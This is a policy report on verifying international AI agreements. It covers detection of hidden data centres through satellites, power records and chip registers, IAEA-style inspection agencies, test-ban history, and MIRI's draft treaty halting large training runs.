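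Even 46% understates what states could find. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, covers the United States more fully than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Much of the missing 54% is therefore probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch hasn't studied. A government could order its own companies to list their sites, and use spies and better satellites to look for a rival's. Even Epoch can assess some distant sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. That puts the Huawei site at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

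In another respect the census is an easy test, because companies built most of these sites openly and often advertised them. Mapping them is only weak evidence that anyone could find a site a government had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that big would draw about a gigawatt, so its power supply would probably expose it long before anyone noticed the missing chips, but much smaller sites are harder to rule out.

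### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define a control's *enforcement breaking point* as the amount of compute at which it stops working. For example, a method might reliably find a site big enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run but miss one big enough only for a 10^24 FLOP run.

Preventing escape has no obvious breaking point of this kind. However little compute a violation needs, inspectors know where the monitored chips are and can cut power to the whole building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also remains workable because so few factories make them. A lower threshold would eventually make a secret chip factory more practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centres verifiers would already be looking for.

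Hidden data centres become harder to recognise as they shrink. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a cooling tower would make a building that small stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

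The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit is thin. It comes from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest one it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the method's true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

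A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day on 16-bit numbers.

| Site | Typical cooling | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s, 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |

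Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site just too small for satellites to recognise would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but could pass 10^24 in about three days. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. Satellites could therefore help considerably in enforcing a limit near 10^27, but very little in enforcing one near 10^24.

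### What lowers the breaking point

One pressure is that algorithms keep improving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that their training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every 2.1 years. A model that takes 290 days to train at a 10-megawatt site today would take as long at a 1-megawatt site about two years from now, and as long on a container of 100 H100s a little over four years from now.

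An agreement that restricted AI research could slow this down. Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under a strict treaty, so each tenfold fall would take 5.7 years. The sites that inspectors had to find would keep shrinking, but more slowly.

More efficient chips have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site full of new chips would do the work of about 41,000 H100s after three years. However, a hidden site could benefit only if it received new chips, so chip tracking would block these gains but not those from better algorithms, which need no physical delivery.

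Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange data so often that developers want them in one building. In a newer family of methods called *DiLoCo*, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. The sites exchange so much less data that ordinary internet connections might be enough.

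Rahman concludes that this approach could exceed every compute threshold that governments have set or researchers have proposed, using only sites too small to require registration. That extrapolates a long way from the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the strictest limit of 10^24. The method also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Ansari nevertheless warns that continued progress could make frontier training harder to detect physically within a decade.

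*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman supports the memory limit because it would force anyone cheating to use smaller models or many more sites, but considers traffic monitoring nearly useless, since operators can encrypt the data and disguise its timing.

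These problems get worse as the number of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* reports growth of 2.6 times in a year. If 5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is missing from the records, one million are unaccounted for. After another year of 2.6-fold growth, the same 5% would be 2.6 million. A secret 10,000-chip site would need only one in every 2,000 of the original 20 million.

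### Searching the electricity grid

Power records could extend detection well below 10 megawatts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied "islands" of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, an island draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as an island's. An island with its own meter would therefore be easy to flag.

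Electricity companies already do something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at roughly 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as a 16-chip island. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful cheat would place each island inside a larger business and draw power through that business's meter. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. Completing a 10^26 FLOP run in two years with 8-bit arithmetic would take about 130 islands. If inspectors visited 2,650 randomly chosen candidate sites a year, they would have about a 5% chance of missing every island over two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator already does about 30,000 inspections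 a year.

Splitting the run into more pieces therefore helps the inspectors, who need to find only one. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A 10^25 run would need 13 islands, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections a year. By the same calculation, a 10^24 run would need two islands and catching it would take about 91,000. Enforcement breaks down here too, though at a much smaller scale than the satellite limit. These figures assume that inspectors who visit the right building always find the chips. If they missed them half the time, the figures for the larger runs would roughly double.

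Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about power records because a steady 10-megawatt load could also be a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill. Parshall's approach depends less on telling these apart from a distance, because the records only have to narrow the candidates to a list that inspectors can work through. The bigger difficulty is that Parshall assumes the meter readings are accurate, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a company within its own borders. A government running a secret project could falsify the readings before handing them to a rival.

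A hidden data centre could also generate its own power, which Parshall leaves out. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The agency that hid the data centre could also hide its power plant, but it would then have two large construction projects to conceal.

### Builders, repair crews and old chips

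Hidden data centres are often easiest to detect during construction. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable and that satellites would probably miss the heat except in shallow, calm water. But perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can track them. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips, which could help find sites hidden in any of these ways.

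Repairs create further evidence after a site opens. At Meta's rate with Llama 3, a site with 10,000 H100s would have an unexpected interruption every five hours, or about 1,400 during a 290-day run. Someone has to fix the faults and get spare parts. Spreading the chips over more than a hundred buildings would also involve electricians, landlords and internet providers, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states, because one government can't easily reach or protect insiders in another.

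The most dependable way to limit hidden stocks is to start tracking chips early. Suppose a register began when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and covered every new chip from then on. If the world's total compute grew 2.6 times a year, the register would cover 62% of it after one year and 85% after two. Rapid growth in the chip supply makes hidden chips harder to find without a register, but it would also quickly raise the share of compute that a register covers.

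The original 20 million would still be outside it. Some owners would declare their chips and others would not, and location pings would help only with chips that have the right security features. The hidden stock would slowly shrink as chips failed, since nobody could legally replace them, but a site with 10,000 working H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than a year. Inspectors would have to account for the old chips owner by owner, and could sensibly start with the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that Epoch files under "other".

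## An international inspection agency on the model of nuclear and chemical weapons control

An AI agreement would need an organisation to collect declarations, send inspectors and judge what they found. Most proposals borrow from three bodies that already monitor compliance with weapons treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which still exists only in preparatory form, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions.

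### What the three bodies do

The IAEA starts from what states declare. Each nuclear facility lists its material by type, amount, form and location, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show sites that a state has not declared.

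Undeclared sites are the agency's hardest problem. After Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives them more information and access to more places. Even so, in 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states it covered. For another 100, it could confirm this only for material the state had declared or placed under inspection. It drew no conclusion about the other 15.

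The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and sorts chemicals into schedules by risk. According to the American Chemical Society, the host state must get inspectors to the site within 12 hours of their arrival in the country, and the opening briefing can last no more than three hours. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site in another member's territory. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state must let the inspectors in, though it may protect sensitive areas.

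By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has dealt with many lesser failures through informal clarifications and technical assistance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under that treaty until defectors exposed the programme.

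The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which has 337 facilities, can detect an explosion without the suspected state's help, because distant sensors can pick up the vibrations it sends through the ground, sea and air. But the treaty has never taken effect, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. As a result, nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

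### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, paired 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI counterparts and discussed three in detail:

- **A database of public information.** The IAEA's system collects news, research papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's census already does part of this job for data centres.
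- **Voluntary reports.** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. AI developers already publish some safety information about their models, and could add compute use and the results of attack tests. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill.
- **Hardware inventories.** Data centres would confidentially list their chips and other equipment. Krawec gives this a low rating because no international body has the authority to demand such lists.

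The easiest tools are the least useful against a government that wants to cheat, since they rely on what it publishes or reveals by accident. Inventories would be much more useful. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and scraps 1,000, so it should end the year with 114,000. If inspectors count 113,000, the operator has to explain where the other 1,000 went.

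This accounting works for chips because a chip can be in only one place, but it fails for models because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the inventory still balances.

| Existing tool | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories of nuclear material | Lists of chips | Yes, if inspectors can count the chips |
| Cameras and seals | Cameras in data centres, seals on racks and cables | Yes, at declared sites |
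| Reports of nuclear exports | Records of chip sales | Yes, while few companies make the chips |
| Swabs for traces of uranium | Signs of heat and power use | Partly, for large data centres; a copied model leaves no such trace |
| Measuring how enriched uranium is | Measuring training compute | Partly, because compute is only a rough guide to danger |
| Schedules of dangerous chemicals | Lists of forbidden capabilities | Poorly, because the same capability can help or harm |

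*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities undermines the whole analogy with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without the measurements that make it work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point using the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspectors could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, using physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

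Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that inspectors should monitor the training run rather than the finished model. Like uranium enrichment, training needs large, expensive and visible equipment. AI equipment also has fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

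An international inspection agency is well suited to agreements that limit large training runs, but much less suited to agreements about who may possess a model or how they may use it. The agency would probably lose track of a model the first time someone stole it, whereas the IAEA can follow a stock of plutonium for decades.

### Inspections that no state has to request

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, tries to address the problem that challenge inspections go unused. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. Institutions relied on remote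 monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

From this they derive a new treaty organisation with three parts:

1. A Global AI Monitoring Network continuously collects electricity data, records of chip exports, usage patterns from cloud companies and data that operators volunteer.
2. Inspectors routinely visit the most important data centres. They also go elsewhere when the network finds an anomaly or a member state asks.
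3. Certain anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government has to accuse another.

An automatic inspection rule matters because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. With such a rule, a small country could get a suspicious site inspected without having to confront the United States or China.

The rule would still need a threshold. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags 1% of them each time. That would trigger 520 unnecessary challenge inspections a year. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number to 52, but a less sensitive alarm will probably miss more real violations. The parties would have to negotiate the threshold in advance, and each would know which of its own sites might set off the alarm.

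The network would also depend far more on cooperation than the test-ban sensors do. A seismic station in one country can record an explosion in another, but the agency would get electricity and cloud records only if a government or company handed them over. National satellites could supply some independent evidence, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the treaty to forbid interference with such surveillance. In their data, only two-party treaties include this protection.

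An automatic trigger for inspections also can't force a state to admit inspectors. Iran blocked the IAEA from its enrichment sites after its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, leaving the agency unable to verify the state of the uranium stockpile. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* that the agency's head expected an interim deal with the United States to bring inspectors back. Iran's foreign ministry had said the day before that no visits to the bombed sites were scheduled. An AI treaty could treat refusal as a breach, but other states would still have to decide how to respond.

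Staffing would be difficult too, because inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspectors' rules from 1997 still largely work.

The Uppsala data are evidence against using an agency for a deal between only the United States and China. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An agency becomes more useful when other countries have to join, host chips or trust the result.

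### Growing an agency step by step

Belfield would build an International AI Agency gradually. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate to spread the benefits of the technology and check that members develop it safely. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share their methods. Governments would then agree on common standards at international summits, and the agency would check whether companies followed them, at first by comparing published documents and, as the last step, by visiting data centres.

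This order follows the IAEA's history. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model text for its inspections until 13 years after its founding. Belfield would also limit the scope of data-centre visits, because companies fear losing trade secrets. The same fear led American drug companies in the 1990s to lobby against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks at the largest sites, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

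A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies. A commission would assess the science, a governance organisation would set standards and might monitor compliance, a collaborative would widen access to AI, and a joint project would do safety research. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. As a middle option, the governance organisation could check whether each country's regulator is doing its job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation.

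| | Uppsala proposal | Belfield's agency | Ho and colleagues' governance organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | A new treaty with many members | Existing national safety institutes | Common safety standards |
| **Main form of checking** | Continuous monitoring | Checks on companies and data centres | Self-reports or reviews of national regulators |
| **Site inspections** | From the start | The last stage | A possible addition |
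| **Reason to join** | Left open | Access to advanced chips | Access to AI or computing, or fear of trade restrictions |

Both gradual designs risk leaving out China, the country that matters most to Washington. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of rivalry, espionage fears and Chinese anger over export controls. Such an agency could harmonise rules among its members but could not tell the United States what China was doing. Ho and colleagues warn that a group of like-minded states decides faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. The Uppsala design avoids this problem only by assuming that the treaty already exists.

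The other weakness of gradual growth is that it is slow. If an AI agency founded in 2027 took as long as the IAEA to agree on its inspection rules, it would not have them until 2040.

### The test ban that left out underground tests

States can fail to agree on how much inspection is enough, even with good instruments and willing negotiators. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, inspectors might have discovered that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

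The dispute came down to the number of inspections allowed each year. A chronology in Time records that in August 1960 the Soviets offered three, against an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in 1961. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, they revived it in December 1962 after two informal conversations without an interpreter led Soviet officials to believe that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Washington lowered its figure to seven in February 1963, but Moscow would not go above three.

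Soviet leaders had also proposed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". President Kennedy's science adviser thought the stations could not replace inspections, because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The parties then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

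*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that the figures of three and seven inspections a year were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Science couldn't settle the number because it depended partly on how much a secret test was worth to Moscow, which seismologists couldn't measure. Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. If a 20% chance of detection were enough to deter cheating, seven inspections would be enough and three would not. If the gain from cheating were larger and deterrence required a 69% chance, both numbers would be too low.

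An AI treaty would raise the same questions about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Opponents could cite any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the treaty. In the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban stressed that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

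Daley expects AI to create a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspectors' access, which raises doubts about its compliance. The other side then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because the tools that find violations can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. Daley's main remedy is to let the inspected state check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, although some information would still leak.

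The parties could also leave out what they can't agree to inspect, such as military data centres, as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. This would make a treaty easier to reach, but the forbidden work could move to the excluded sites. In August 1963, the month the three governments signed the test ban, American agencies began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

### Could inspectors work in China?

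The IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China, where its inspectors work with the country's atomic energy authority and nuclear safety regulator. This shows that Beijing can host foreign inspectors and cooperate with them on technical matters.

IAEA safeguards on nuclear-weapon states are much looser than an AI treaty would need. China and the United States are two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which accept safeguards through *voluntary offers*. The IAEA reported for 2024 that nuclear material at "selected facilities" in these states had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. It drew no conclusion about the rest of their nuclear programmes. If China and the United States offered AI inspectors only selected commercial data centres, each could train a forbidden model elsewhere.

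The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent because it binds China and the United States to the same rules as other members, including the duty to accept challenge inspections. But no member had requested one by 2021, so the convention provides little evidence of how either country would behave if inspectors wanted to enter a secret military site.

Inspectors in China might also have to deal with local officials whose interests differ from Beijing's. During an anti-pollution campaign from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their industries. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that hosted a prized AI company would have similar reasons to delay a visit or alter its records. The agency would therefore need the central government's backing and data directly from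 its own instruments, though neither would protect it if the central government itself cheated.

### What exists now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a global scientific commission. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they did not want to politicise the evidence. This restraint may help the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but it would be hard to combine with judging whether one of them had cheated. The panel's report informed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states that month. The dialogue's current mandate ends with its next meeting, in New York in May 2027.

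China is building a separate institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It would be well suited to the benefit-sharing half of a dual mandate, but the United States might be unwilling to accept inspectors from an organisation that China created.

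Britain's plan comes closest to verification. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal, and "independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring an auditor to foreign inspectors entering a data centre. None of these bodies or plans currently provides the power to inspect.

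Technical work could start before governments grant such powers. Krawec suggests an international research programme on AI verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, although China is not an OECD member. For the test ban, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in much shorter cycles, and could begin with American and Chinese specialists running parallel tests of what each monitoring method detects and which secrets it exposes.

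## A treaty to halt superintelligence: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Many proposals for an inspection agency leave open the details of the rule it would enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with a very strict rule, a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would stop everyone, including themselves, from training more capable general-purpose AI until researchers had learned to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

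Article I bans the development and use of artificial superintelligence and requires each member to prevent both within its borders. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not test for that ability, so Article II treats any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Disputes would then be about how much computing a project used, which inspectors can measure, rather than what its developer intended.

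### Two governments, two vetoes

An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, review training runs and coordinate inspections. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could later expand its own membership. Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that the rules can change quickly.

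Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is sensitive. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the agency. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version also has fifteen articles but spreads power more widely. It would create the International Superintelligence Agency.

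| | MIRI report | Book version |
|---|---|---|
| **Council** | United States and China, each with a veto | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| **Challenge inspections** | Both governments must agree | A majority is enough |
| **Medium-sized training runs** | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | Approval is automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days |
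| **Details of those runs** | Go to both governments | Stay with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| **Restricted research** | Work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Any improvement in frontier methods, and all AI research outside machine learning |

The voting rules matter most for challenge inspections. The MIRI report would require each member to open a suspected site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year, far more than the three or seven that test-ban negotiators argued over in 1963. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each government would still have its spies and satellites, but the procedure is weakest against the two states most able to build superintelligence. The book's majority vote avoids this problem, but neither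 power seems likely to let other governments outvote it on access to a military site.

### The training limits

Article IV and its definitions sort training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |

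*Post-training* means further training of a finished model. The draft extends the term to any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers have released many such models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall them, but the draft's limit on post-training would make large improvements to them illegal.

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. A new algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

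The ban starts well below the compute used for existing frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. A government would therefore have to forbid new models that fall below both of these thresholds.

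Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for setting the limit so low. First, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Second, better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If training efficiency has kept tripling each year since DeepSeek released V3 two years ago, a developer could now match that model with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the limit. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

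Compute is still a crude measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) warns that it does not track every risk or show precisely how harmful a model may be, and recommends using a threshold as a filter. MIRI's lower threshold is a filter, but its upper one is a ban. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

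Much of today's AI use could continue. The limits apply to training, so companies could keep selling access to existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could build specialised systems for medicine, science or industry, and the Technical Body could allow particular training runs above the limit, for example for self-driving cars. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips, though the Council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

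### Sixteen chips

Training limits are of little use if developers can train in secret, so Article V requires nearly all AI chips to be kept at declared sites. It applies to any *covered chip cluster*, meaning a set of AI chips with more processing power or more memory than 16 H100s. The November 2025 text set a threshold only for processing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added the memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes to make it harder to spread secret training over many small sites.

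Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over any network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would stay within the limit, but adding a third would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would own a covered cluster by accident, but a well-funded university laboratory might.

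The 16-chip limit reinforces the training limits because a small cluster takes so long to do a large run. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10^15. Dividing each training limit by this rate gives the times in the middle column below. Scher and colleagues instead assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's top speed, and 50% utilisation.

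| Limit | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring starts | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training ban | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, training ban | 5 years | 2 years |

An unmonitored owner could therefore pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the main ban's threshold. The post-training limit looks less secure, because an owner with sixteen chips could exceed it in ten weeks to six months and could start from a downloaded model that had already taken far more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

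Members would have 120 days to find all their covered clusters, move them to declared sites and give the Technical Body a register of them. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that members could not evade the rules by reporting working chips as broken.

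The deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. Under the report's own timetable, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and finding them would be even harder if a government hid its own.

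At the declared sites, inspectors would use methods such as cameras, power readings and re-run workloads. If these could not rule out forbidden training, Article VII would require the owner to switch the chips off. This rule lets the treaty start before the monitoring tools are ready, but a large part of the industry could have to shut down because the tools are immature.

### Limits on research

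Without limits on research, better algorithms would soon undermine the limits on chips. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two chips after two years, and a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so governments would by then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

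Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Article VIII therefore restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits;
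- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

The Technical Body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work.

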